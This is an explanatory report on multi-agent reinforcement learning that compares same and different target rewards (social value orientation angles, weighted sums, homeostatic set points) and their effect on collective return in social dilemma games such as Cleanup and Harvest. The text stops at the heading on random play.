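# Same or different target rewards for each agent, and their effect on collective return in multi-agent reinforcement learning

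## Social dilemmas, collective return and target rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At every step, each agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called its reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, in practice a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over one round of play, called an episode.

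A single agent's return is a reasonable measure of how well it has learned. Groups are harder to assess because one agent's gain can be another's loss. Designers can let each agent learn from its own reward alone or give it a target, such as a preferred split of reward between itself and everyone else. The target can be the same for the whole group or differ from agent to agent. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers working on games with conflicting interests had typically used the same setting for every agent. They then tried varying it across agents.

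### The Markov game

A Markov game is played in steps. At each step, the current state and all the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state and of the reward each player receives. In a fishery, for example, the state is the stock of fish and the actions are the boats' catches. Next year's stock depends on what every boat catches this year, and each boat earns from its own catch.

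The games discussed here are usually also partially observable, so each agent sees only part of the state, such as a window of the map around itself. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test suite of games whose rules agents have to discover by exploring. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment changes during training, and a policy that earned high reward early on can earn low reward later, even though the rules stay the same.

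Agents are also trained to maximise a slightly different quantity from the one researchers report. Reported returns are plain sums of rewards, but training normally maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 200 steps ahead counts for about 13% of its full value in training, which matters a good deal in games where greed causes harm only later.

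### When selfish play makes everyone poorer

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. Cooperating takes hundreds of small moves, and an agent has to learn how to do it, whereas a player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma just picks "cooperate" or "defect".

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the definition that later work has kept. They sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare what each kind earns on average. A game counts as a sequential social dilemma if:

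1. players earn more when all of them cooperate than when all of them defect;
2. a cooperator among cooperators earns more than a cooperator whom defectors exploit;
3. defecting pays better than cooperating when few players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

The games have too many states for anyone to list the cooperative policies by hand, so Hughes and colleagues restricted what some agents could do. In one game they removed some agents' ability to do the communal work, and in the other they stopped some agents from over-harvesting. They then trained the agents and plotted what one player would earn by cooperating or by defecting as the number of other cooperators changed. These plots, called Schelling diagrams, confirmed that both games are social dilemmas.

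### Cleanup and HarvestPatch

McKee and colleagues used two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. In both, five players move around a grid for 1000 steps and earn reward only by eating apples, which are worth +1 each. Each player sees a 15×15 window centred on itself and can fire a punishment beam. The beam subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from that of the player it hits, so a single hit lowers the collective return by 51. Agents can use the beam to deter free-riders, but it also pushes returns below zero early in training, before they learn to stop firing at one another.

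In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river that collects waste. In their settings, a piece of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and they stop growing at saturation. Each episode begins with the river already saturated, so no agent gets any reward until one of them cleans. Cleaning gives no reward and works only at short range, so the cleaner has to leave the apples while the others stay and eat them. Waste keeps appearing, so the cleaning is never finished. Economists would call this a public goods dilemma, in which an individual has to give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares.

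HarvestPatch is a commons dilemma, in which players are tempted to take too much. It is based on Harvest, a version of the game in Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples grow in separate patches. An eaten apple can grow back only while other apples remain within a radius of three cells, and the patches are too far apart to reseed one another. Once a player eats the last apple in a patch, no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode. McKee and colleagues call that last apple "endangered".

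Apples regrow slowly when restraint matters most. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, which used a radius of two, an empty cell with one apple nearby had a 0.005 chance of regrowing at each step, against 0.05 with three or more nearby, so the average wait was 200 steps rather than 20. Eating an endangered apple gives a reward of 1 immediately, while leaving it alone is rewarded only later, and only if every other player leaves it alone too.

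The two games call for different kinds of cooperation, which affects what a mix of target rewards could do. A Cleanup group can in principle manage with a few dedicated cleaners and a few dedicated eaters. HarvestPatch has no communal job to give to a specialist, and one greedy agent can undo everyone else's restraint. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *OpenSocialJax*, which put large language models into harder versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. One cooperative agent could keep the river usable in Clean Up, to its own detriment, but could not save the apples in Commons Harvest.

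Both games are still standard tests, though their names and rules vary slightly. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt them to run on graphics processors, with an 11×11 view instead of 15×15. Group sizes also vary. With these differences, raw apple counts from different versions are not directly comparable.

### Scoring a group

Collective return is the sum of the environment's rewards to all agents over an episode. Median return is the return of the middle agent when agents are ranked by return. The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It ranges from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get the same.

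In an invented example, five agents end an episode of Cleanup with returns of 240, 180, 50, 20 and 10. Their collective return is 500, and their median return is 50, half the average of 100. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between all ten pairs of agents, 1240, divided by the number of agents times the total return, 5 × 500 = 2500. This gives 0.496, and the equality score is one minus that, or about 0.50. If each agent had earned 100 instead, the collective return would still be 500, but the median would be 100 and the equality score 1.

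In a group of five, the equality score cannot fall below 0.2, its value when one agent takes everything. This minimum approaches 0 as the group grows. The score also stops making sense when fines push some returns below zero, because it divides by the total return, which can then be close to zero.

Collective return is the traditional measure, and the one this report is about. McKee and colleagues added median return because the total can be high even when a few agents eat and the rest go without. The median can also miss inequality. If the two poorest agents in the invented group lost their last 30 apples to the richest, the median would still be 50. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) therefore also reports the lowest return in the group, which was zero for the most productive set of learners in its main Clean Up comparison.

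Published figures for collective return also need to be compared carefully, because Leibo and colleagues report the average return per agent rather than the sum, and the formula that Hughes and colleagues give divides by the number of steps. For groups of equal size playing episodes of equal length, these measures produce the same ranking but different values.

### Two kinds of target reward

A target reward is what an agent's learning signal steers it towards. In one sense of the term, it is a split of reward between the agent and the others. The usual version is Social Value Orientation (SVO), a concept from social psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide resources with others. For learning agents, SVO is expressed as an angle, where 0° is selfish, 45° weighs self and others equally, and 90° is fully altruistic. In McKee and colleagues' version, the agent receives an internal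 penalty whenever the actual split differs from its target angle.

That penalty is internal to the agent. The environment still gives +1 per apple, and collective return counts only those rewards. A target split also doesn't depend on the total reward. Five agents with 5 apples each and five agents with 300 each have both divided their reward equally, so a 45° target fits both cases equally well. If such a target raises the group's total, it must do so indirectly, by changing who cleans or who holds back.

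The other sense of target is a level of the agent's own reward. This idea is older and comes from studies of simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010), a player tends to repeat an action if its payoff was above the player's aspiration level and to switch if it was below. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011), this level changes with the payoffs the player receives. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) similarly defines reward as getting closer to a set point, but the set point is an internal bodily state, something like a healthy energy level, rather than a level of reward.

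A target level concerns only the agent's own reward. An agent with a target of 50 apples may leave more for its neighbours, but only as a side effect, and it would meet its target equally well if they had none.

A group is homogeneous if all its members have the same target and heterogeneous if their targets differ. Both terms also have several other meanings.

### Unlike targets, unlike policies, unlike abilities

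*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which agents can differ. They can differ in their objective (the reward function), their policy, what they can observe, how the world acts on them and how they act on the world. The last three can be grouped as abilities.

In Cleanup, two agents have different targets if one has an SVO target of 0° and the other has a target of 90°. They have different policies if one heads for the river whenever it sees waste and the other, given the same view, stays in the orchard. They have different abilities if one has a cleaning beam that reaches twice as far.

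*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explicitly allows for agents that share an objective but behave differently, and separate networks trained on the same target can end up that way. Agents with different targets can also behave alike. For example, agents with targets of 0° and 10° might both learn never to clean. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the diversity of policies directly instead of inferring it from the diversity of targets.

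Watching the agents play does not settle the matter either. A policy maps observations to actions, so two agents running an identical policy will act differently when they stand in different places. For example, one agent may clean because it sees waste while the other eats because it sees apples. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that different behaviour does not by itself show that agents are of different underlying types.

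Unequal earnings are just as ambiguous. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies dilemmas in which agents differ in their abilities, access to resources or payoffs, so two agents can behave identically and still earn different amounts.

Giving agents different payoffs changes both their objectives and the measure of collective return. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Clean Up in which an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. By Hu and colleagues' definition, this is a difference in objective, just as a mix of SVO targets is. But it also means that collective return rises whenever one of those two agents eats an apple that one of the other three would have eaten, even though no more apples have grown. A test of target rewards alone therefore needs an environment that gives every agent the same payoff for the same event.

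### Mixed targets, one target or chance

The question is whether a heterogeneous group reaches a higher collective return than a homogeneous one in a sequential social dilemma, and whether either does better than a group that acts at random.

Random play can be a hard baseline to beat in a commons game, because agents that act at random harvest poorly and so leave apples to regrow. At the worst point of their training, Perolat and colleagues' selfish learners collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they were still acting at random.

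Replacing five selfish agents with a mixture of selfish and altruistic ones changes both the spread of target rewards and their average. If the mixed group then achieves a higher collective return, the gain may come from the added altruism rather than from the differences between agents. Showing that the mixture itself helps requires comparing it with a homogeneous group that has the same average target, or finding that it outperforms every homogeneous group.

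## How a target reward changes an agent's incentives

Researchers have used the same SVO angle in two different formulas, and a target of 45° can push an agent in opposite directions under the two. Setting a target level for the agent's own reward affects its incentives in a third way. The effect of a mix of targets on a group depends on which formula its members learn from.

### Given and effective payoffs

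The idea behind the angle comes from interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in a 1978 book on interpersonal relations. As McKee and colleagues describe it, the rules of a game fix a table of payoffs, the "given matrix". Each player reweighs those payoffs by how much they care about the other player's share, and acts on the resulting "effective matrix".

Madhushani and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the exploited cooperator gets 0. A player who counts only its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. An altruist who counts only the other player's payoff always does better by cooperating, which is worth 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 1 against a defector. A competitive player, who counts its own payoff minus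 the other player's, still defects.

Kelley and Thibaut also noticed that two prosocial players are not always the best pair. In a number of games, once one person acts prosocially, the other does better to follow the given payoffs. In Madhushani and colleagues' version of the game Chicken, for example, two cooperators get 3 each, a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 2, and two defectors get nothing. An altruist always cooperates here too, so two altruists earn a total of 6, but an altruist and a selfish player earn 7. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the same mixed pair earns 5 and two altruists earn 6. Whether unlike preferences raise the total therefore depends on the payoffs, even in games this small.

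Psychologists calculate a person's social value orientation angle from their choices. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a test in which a person makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing resources with someone else. The angle is the arctangent of (average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50). Above 57.15° the person counts as altruistic, from 22.45° to 57.15° as cooperative, from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualist, and below −12.04° as competitive. For a learning agent, the designer picks the angle first, and the agent's choices follow from it.

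### The angle penalty

McKee and colleagues compare the split an agent observes with the split it is supposed to want:

observed angle = atan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The agent learns to maximise this utility instead of its plain reward. If it has earned 4 and the others have earned 4 on average, the observed angle is 45°. If it has earned 8 instead, the angle is 26.6°, and an agent with a 45° target is penalised for the 18.4° gap. The agent's own reward keeps its full weight whatever the target. Guo and colleagues still use this formula in SocialJax.

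The rewards in the first line can't be those of a single step. Apples arrive one at a time, so on a step when only the agent eats, the angle would be 0°, and on a step when only a neighbour eats, it would be 90°. Two agents taking turns at the same tree would seem to swing between greed and sacrifice. McKee and colleagues therefore borrow a running record from Hughes and colleagues, who needed it for inequity aversion, a penalty on gaps in the amounts agents earn:

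record now = γλ × record one step ago + reward now

γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. If γλ were 0.95, the reward from an apple would count half as much after about 14 steps. Every agent must be able to see every other agent's reward record. Mohamed and colleagues tried to remove this requirement.

The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so a single apple changes it most when apples are scarce. When every agent's record is 1, eating one more apple moves an agent's angle by 18°, compared with less than 1° when every record is 30.

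The angle also stays the same when no agent eats, because all the records shrink by the same factor at each step and their ratio doesn't change. So an agent that is ahead keeps incurring the penalty until the others eat. This is probably the penalty's most useful property in a dilemma, since it discourages greed during the shortages that greed causes.

The weight w sets how much an agent is penalised for missing its target. When w is zero, the agent is an ordinary selfish learner. McKee and colleagues tried a range of values on groups made up entirely of altruistic (90°) agents and kept the values that gave the highest collective return, 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. They used the same weights for every other group, so any bias from the tuning would favour the all-altruist groups.

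The unit of the angle matters as much as w does. In radians, a gap of 18.4° is 0.32, which at w = 0.2 reduces the agent's reward by 0.064 per step. After 16 steps in which nobody ate, an agent that took the extra apple in the example above would have lost more reward than the apple gave it, ignoring discounting. In degrees, the same gap would reduce the reward by 3.7 per step, which would outweigh the apple in a single step. A published weight therefore has the same effect only if the angle is measured in the same unit.

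The formula breaks down in a few places:

- **Nobody has eaten.** The ratio is zero over zero, and the programmer has to supply an angle. Every episode of Cleanup starts this way.
- **One side has a negative record.** Demir and colleagues point out that a negative angle is ambiguous. The agent may be gaining while the others lose, or losing while they gain.
- **Both sides have negative records.** Two minus signs cancel. Suppose an agent with an empty record uses its beam on one of four neighbours whose records are also empty. The shot costs it 1 and costs the neighbour 50, or 12.5 on average across the four. Taken literally, the formula gives atan(12.5), about 85°, which is almost perfect altruism.

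Agents often fire beams early in training, so these cases are not rare. To address them, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's record to run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value it has reached so far and 1 is the highest. This keeps the angle between 0° and 90°.

### The weighted sum

Madhushani and colleagues drop the penalty and mix the rewards directly:

effective reward = own reward × cos θ + mean reward of the others × sin θ

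At 0° the agent learns only from its own reward, and at 90° only from the others' rewards. At 45° both get a weight of 0.71. At −15°, the lowest angle that Madhushani and colleagues used, the agent's own reward has a weight of 0.97 and the others' rewards have a weight of −0.26, so an increase in the others' rewards lowers the agent's target reward.

This version needs no smoothing. Weighting the agents' rewards at each step and adding them up gives the same result as weighting their totals at the end, so it doesn't matter whether two agents eat on the same step. Zero rewards from an empty orchard and negative rewards from fines also cause no problems.

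The formula's weakness is that, at a fixed angle θ, it gives each other agent less weight as the group grows, because it averages their rewards. In a group of five at 45°, an apple that one neighbour eats counts for only a quarter as much as an apple the agent eats itself, so the agent would rather eat one apple than let its neighbours have three. To value everyone's apples equally, it needs tan θ = n − 1, where n is the number of agents. That is 45° for two agents, 76° for five and about 84° for ten.

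*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the same condition on a different scale. An altruism level of 1 on its scale means valuing one's own and others' welfare equally, but the game becomes fully cooperative only when every agent's level is n − 1. In SocialJax's reward exchange method, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. When s is 1/n, all agents learn from the same common reward. With five agents, each keeps 20%, which is equivalent to the 76° trade-off.

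In a group of five, an agent with an angle above 76° gives too little weight to its own reward relative to its neighbours'. At 90°, it would give up ten apples so that each of its four neighbours could have one more, leaving the group with six fewer. It also gets no reward for eating, even when the apple would otherwise go to waste.

### The same angle, different incentives

The two formulas differ at 45°, which researchers usually call the prosocial setting. The table shows three invented outcomes for an agent in a group of five.

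| Own reward | Others' mean reward | Group total | Gap from a 45° target | Weighted sum at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0° | 4.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 39 | 26.6° | 8.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 150 | 0° | 42.4 |

The penalty is the same in the first and third rows, so an agent gains from moving to the third only because its own reward rises, as a selfish agent would. The second row is more troubling because the agent's utility falls from 3 to 3 minus a penalty, even though its own reward is the same as in the first row. The agent therefore does better in the first row, where its neighbours are poorer and the group earns 24 less. Under the weighted sum, the second row is worth twice as much as the first.

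Demir and colleagues saw trained agents act on this incentive. In their version of Harvest, five agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5, and a hit from the beam removed an agent from the game for 25 steps. With the angle penalty, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were aiming at the high-reward agents, because removing them narrowed the gap in rewards. The imbalance disappeared when rescaled records were combined with agent-specific weights and local information about the others' rewards.

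The formulas also differ at the ends of the range. At 0°, the weighted sum makes the agent purely selfish, while the penalty makes it slightly competitive because the penalty grows as the others earn more. At 90°, an agent under the weighted sum has no reason to eat, while an agent under the penalty still gets its +1, minus a penalty for the change in the split. Mohamed and colleagues use a third variant, which adds the weighted sum to the ordinary reward. If the added term has a weight of 1, and ignoring smoothing, 90° in their variant sets the same trade-off as 45° in the plain sum. "45° agents" in different papers may therefore have quite different incentives.

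A designer who wants both a large total and an even split can set the two separately. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use this formula:

utility = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × others^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how averse it is to inequality. When ρ = 1, the target reward is a weighted sum of the two rewards. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller reward counts. With α at 0.5, a split of 8 and 4 scores 6 when ρ = 1, while a split of 5 and 5 scores 5. In the limit of minus infinity, the uneven split scores 4 and the even split still scores 5. Wei and colleagues also use expected future returns instead of a record of past rewards. A record of past rewards makes an agent that has just cleaned the river appear badly off, even if it is about to earn a high reward.

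### Cleaning or picking

Suppose an agent in Cleanup can spend its time either cleaning or picking apples. Cleaning gives it nothing and gives the others an average of 10 each. Picking gives it 6 and gives the others an average of 3 each. Under the weighted sum, cleaning is worth 10 sin θ and picking is worth 6 cos θ + 3 sin θ. Cleaning is therefore better when 7 sin θ > 6 cos θ, or tan θ > 6/7, which corresponds to an angle above about 40.6°.

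In a group of five, cleaning brings a total of 40 apples and picking brings 18. Every agent with a target angle below 40.6° picks, which leaves the group with 22 fewer apples than cleaning would. Agents at 10° and 35° therefore behave the same way, while agents at 40° and 41° behave differently. Giving agents different targets does not change their behavior if all the targets lie on the same side of the threshold.

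The angle penalty sets a different threshold from the weighted sum. Cleaning produces an observed angle of 90° and picking produces one of 26.6°, so only targets above the midpoint, 58.3°, are closer to cleaning. An agent with a 50° target would clean under the weighted sum but pick under the penalty. Even an agent with a 90° target has to weigh the lower penalty for cleaning against the six apples it gives up. With w at 0.2 and angles in radians, cleaning lowers its penalty by about 0.22 per step, so it would need about 27 steps to make up for the lost apples.

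The threshold also depends on what the other agents are doing. Suppose another agent is already cleaning. If the agent picks, it now gets 8 and so does each of the others. If it cleans, it gets 0 and each of the others gets 11. Cleaning still gives the higher total, 44 against 40, but under the weighted sum the agent needs an angle above 69.4° to choose it. Five agents at 60° would each clean if nobody else did and pick once somebody had started, so their shared angle doesn't determine which of them starts. An agent at 75° would clean in both cases.

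In real games, a choice can also affect later rewards. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents in a five-player game in which a red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it, while a blue one gives the eater nothing and divides 0.75 among the other four. Based on those rewards alone, an agent would prefer blue only if its angle were above 79°. Of their five agents, at −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°, only the 90° agent would choose it. But eating a red mushroom releases spores only for more red ones, while eating a blue one releases spores for red, green and blue. An agent that learns to expect those later mushrooms may prefer blue at a lower angle.

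### A target level for the agent's own reward

The best-developed version of a target level comes from models of hunger and thirst. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, call the distance between an internal state and its set point the "drive", and measure reward by how much an outcome reduces it. For a single quantity, the simplest form is:

reward = |target − level before| − |target − level after|

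If the target is 50 apples, the twenty-first apple moves the agent from 30 away to 29 away, for a reward of +1. The fifty-first moves it from 0 away to 1 away, for a reward of −1. The agent therefore has the same incentives as a selfish one below the target, but each apple above it brings a negative reward. If the drive is the squared distance instead, the twenty-first apple is worth 59 and the fiftieth only 1, so an agent far below its target learns much more strongly from each apple than one that has nearly reached it.

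Yoshida and colleagues show that maximising this reward with discounting amounts to minimising the discounted sum of future distances from the set point. An agent therefore benefits from reaching its target early. In HarvestPatch, an agent that has not yet reached its target of 50 apples has much the same reason as a selfish agent to eat an endangered apple, and it will hold back, if at all, only after reaching the target.

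An agent's incentives also depend on whether the quantity being kept at a target falls over time. In one environment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, energy falls by 0.003 per step and a meal restores 0.1, so an agent has to eat about once every 33 steps to maintain its energy. A running count of apples never falls, so an agent that reaches its target early has no reason to collect more for the rest of the episode.

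What happens above the target depends on the version:

- **Two-sided set point.** The agent avoids further reward. Five agents that each hit a target of 50 exactly will have a collective return of 250, however many apples the orchard could have grown.
- **One-sided set point.** *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also covers a version that penalises deviation in one direction only. If only shortfalls count, the agent is indifferent to extra apples and may or may not leave them for others.
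- **Satisficing.** The agent stops looking for something better but keeps doing what already works, so it may go on eating well past its target.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a satisficing agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown odds of reward. The agent scores each action by subtracting its aspiration level from the action's average reward and multiplying the result by the number of times it has tried the action. It then picks the action with the highest score. Suppose one action has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.7, both averages fall short, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, and the agent explores the less familiar action. With an aspiration level of 0.3, both averages exceed it, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent sticks with the familiar action even though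 its average is lower. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on an action above its aspiration level if there is one, so it settles on the best action if only that action is above the level.

A target can also be a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning method for an agent whose expected totals must fall within a given set. The method uses the remaining freedom to choose more cautious actions. In principle, a designer could use that freedom to favour the group instead, but the method handles one decision-maker with a known model of its environment, which is very different from five agents learning at once.

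Suppose an agent with a two-sided target starts with zero reward and must choose between cleaning, which leaves it at 0, and picking, which brings it to 6. If its target is above 3, it picks, because 6 is closer to the target than 0 is. If its target is below 3, it prefers to stay at 0, and is indifferent between cleaning and standing still.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* tested whether an agent rewarded only for meeting its own set point would still help a partner. The agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner who couldn't reach any. It rarely passed the food, and letting it see the partner's energy level made little difference. It shared once the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to its own, which made its reward depend partly on the partner's outcome, much as the weighted sum does.

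## The two baselines: groups with one shared target, and random play

The strength of a homogeneous baseline depends heavily on the group's target. In the Clean Up game of SocialJax, seven agents that each learn from their own reward get a return of 0, while seven agents that each give away part of their reward reach 1780. A mixed group with a return of 500 would do much better than the first group but much worse than the second.

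### Selfish groups

Free-riding means benefiting from other agents' work without doing any of it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a public goods game. In a simplified version, five players have a dollar each, and every dollar a player contributes triples in value before all five split it equally. A contributor gets back only 60 cents of the value their own dollar creates, so they lose 40 cents by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet each player ends up with $3 if everybody contributes and $1 if nobody does.

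Clean Up is harsher because, as Guo and colleagues found, apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents cooperate. A selfish agent that cleans alone produces no apples, so it has no chance to learn that cleaning matters. Once enough others clean, it gets more reward by staying in the orchard.

Whether selfish agents ruin a shared resource depends on how many agents there are. Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest, starting with one player and adding more. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the map early in the episode and the return collapsed. A single agent playing alone earned the highest total return.

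An agent that eats an apple gets the whole apple, but the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose that eating one apple too early reduces the group's later harvest by 4.5 apples. The eater's share of that loss is 1.1 apples in a group of four, so a selfish agent does better to wait, but only 0.9 in a group of five, so it does better to eat. A selfish group can therefore be a respectable baseline with four players and a very weak one with seven.

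### Groups that learn from a common reward

Under a common reward, every agent learns from the group's total. Agents no longer gain by free-riding, because cleaning that raises the total also raises the cleaner's own reward. A group that learned perfectly would achieve the highest possible collective return, since that is what it maximises. If a group falls short of that, the cause is its learning rather than its incentives.

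One difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose action earned the reward. Suppose that, over a short stretch of play, each of seven agents is equally likely to eat one apple or none. An agent that learns from its own reward sees a difference of 1 between eating and not eating. If it learns from the total, it also sees the other six agents' apples, and their sum varies with a standard deviation of about 1.2. This noise is larger than the difference the agent is trying to detect. With 24 other agents, the standard deviation would be about 2.4. Cleaning is even harder to credit, because its effect comes later and through apples that other agents eat.

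This can lead to the lazy agent problem, in which some agents stop doing part of the task because they already receive reward from others' work. Unlike a free-rider, who gains by not working, a lazy agent under a common reward would receive more reward if it worked. It hasn't learned this because its reward looks much the same whether or not it works.

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, once with individual rewards and once with shared rewards. In a game where agents carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running, sharing rewards lowered the return per agent from 82 to 49 with A3C, from 238 to 5 with OPRE and from 186 to 74 with V-MPO. They took this as a sign of lazy agents. Agents in this game gain from doing the work themselves, so sharing rewards solved little and made learning harder.

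The problem tends to get worse as the group grows. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones trained on a shared reward succeeded far less often as their grid grew, while drones with individual rewards held up better. Teams of language models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five recurring failures, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent challenge in both older and newer systems.

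Still, a common reward doesn't always fail. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective signal, without trying to measure individual contributions. It cites earlier work in which plain learning from a team reward matched specialised credit-assignment methods on StarCraft benchmarks, and other work in which hide-and-seek players with a team reward learned to divide labour.

*s³* (2026) avoids the problem by having eight teams attempt the same task. Each team's score is the difference between its reward and the eight-team average, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training applies that score to everything the team's members wrote. If four teams earn 1 and four earn 0, the scores are about +1 and −1. An idle member of a successful team also gets +1, but if idleness is equally common in successful and failed teams, the positive and negative scores for it cancel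 out over many comparisons. However, these are cooperative tasks in which no agent has to give anything up for the others, so the results may not carry over to social dilemmas.

### How much reward to share

Guo and colleagues compared individual rewards, a common reward, and three levels in between. They describe each level by the ratio of what an agent gains from a neighbour's apple to what it gains from one of its own. The ratio is 0 with individual rewards and 1 with a common reward. At 0.5 in a group of seven, each agent keeps 25% of its reward and gives 12.5% to each of the other six. In the weighted-sum version of SVO, this trade-off corresponds to an angle of 71.6°, and a common reward corresponds to 80.5°.

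The table shows the mean returns, with the highest for each game in bold.

| Game | How agents cooperate | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leave the other player's coins alone | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | **164** |
| Harvest: Open | Let apples regrow | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, in rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | **338** |
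| Harvest: Partnership | The same, in rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | **342** |
| Clean Up | Clean the river | 0 | 1260 | **1780** | 1310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mine gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 727 | **741** | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Eat mushrooms that feed the others | 232 | 342 | **415** | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Give away tokens, which triples them | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** |
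| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 233 | **260** | 226 | 227 |

Individual rewards came last in all nine games. A common reward had the highest mean return in five games, and a ratio of 0.5 had the highest in the other four. Some of the gaps are tiny, so Guo and colleagues also looked for the smallest ratio that came within 5% of the best return. It was 0.25 in Coop Mining, 0.5 in Coins, Clean Up, Mushrooms and Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.75 in the Closed and Partnership versions of Harvest. Only Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement needed a fully common reward.

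In Clean Up, the agents in the common-reward group were learning to maximise the total, yet the group earned 970, barely more than half of what the group with a ratio of 0.5 earned. The standard deviations were 90 and 340, so the gap is large even allowing for noise. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier. In the earlier example with seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 would halve the noise from the other six, from about 1.2 to 0.6, while leaving the agent's own apple at full value. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison of returns doesn't test it directly.

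In Harvest: Open, by contrast, a ratio of 0.25 barely helped, because a single agent can end a patch's regrowth for everyone by taking its last apple. Guo and colleagues think restraint is harder without walls to divide the resource.

They also found almost identical training curves for agents that shared one neural network and agents that each had their own, using individual and common rewards. Separate networks let agents learn different policies, but this alone did not raise the return of agents with the same target.

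### Groups of identical altruists

Unlike a common reward, the weighted sum at 90° gives an agent nothing for the apples it eats itself. Suppose five altruists with this target stand around one ripe apple. The group earns 1 if any of them eats it, but the agent that eats it gets a target reward of 0 while the others get 0.25 each, so each agent would rather wait for another to eat it.

In Clean Up, the same five agents would all prefer the river to the orchard. Cleaning helps others only if somebody eats the apples that grow, so if all five only clean, their collective return is zero. They would do better if one of them had a different target, or if chance events during training led one of them to the orchard.

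Even with the milder angle penalty, Guo and colleagues saw signs of the problem in altruistic groups, those trained at 90°. Across the three Harvest games, these groups left an average of 23 to 38 apples on the map, compared with 18 to 24 for groups with a common reward. Guo and colleagues say that agents may deliberately leave apples for others and, in extreme cases, may pick none. In Harvest: Open, the altruistic groups' return was 255, compared with 420 for groups with a common reward.

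### Acting at random

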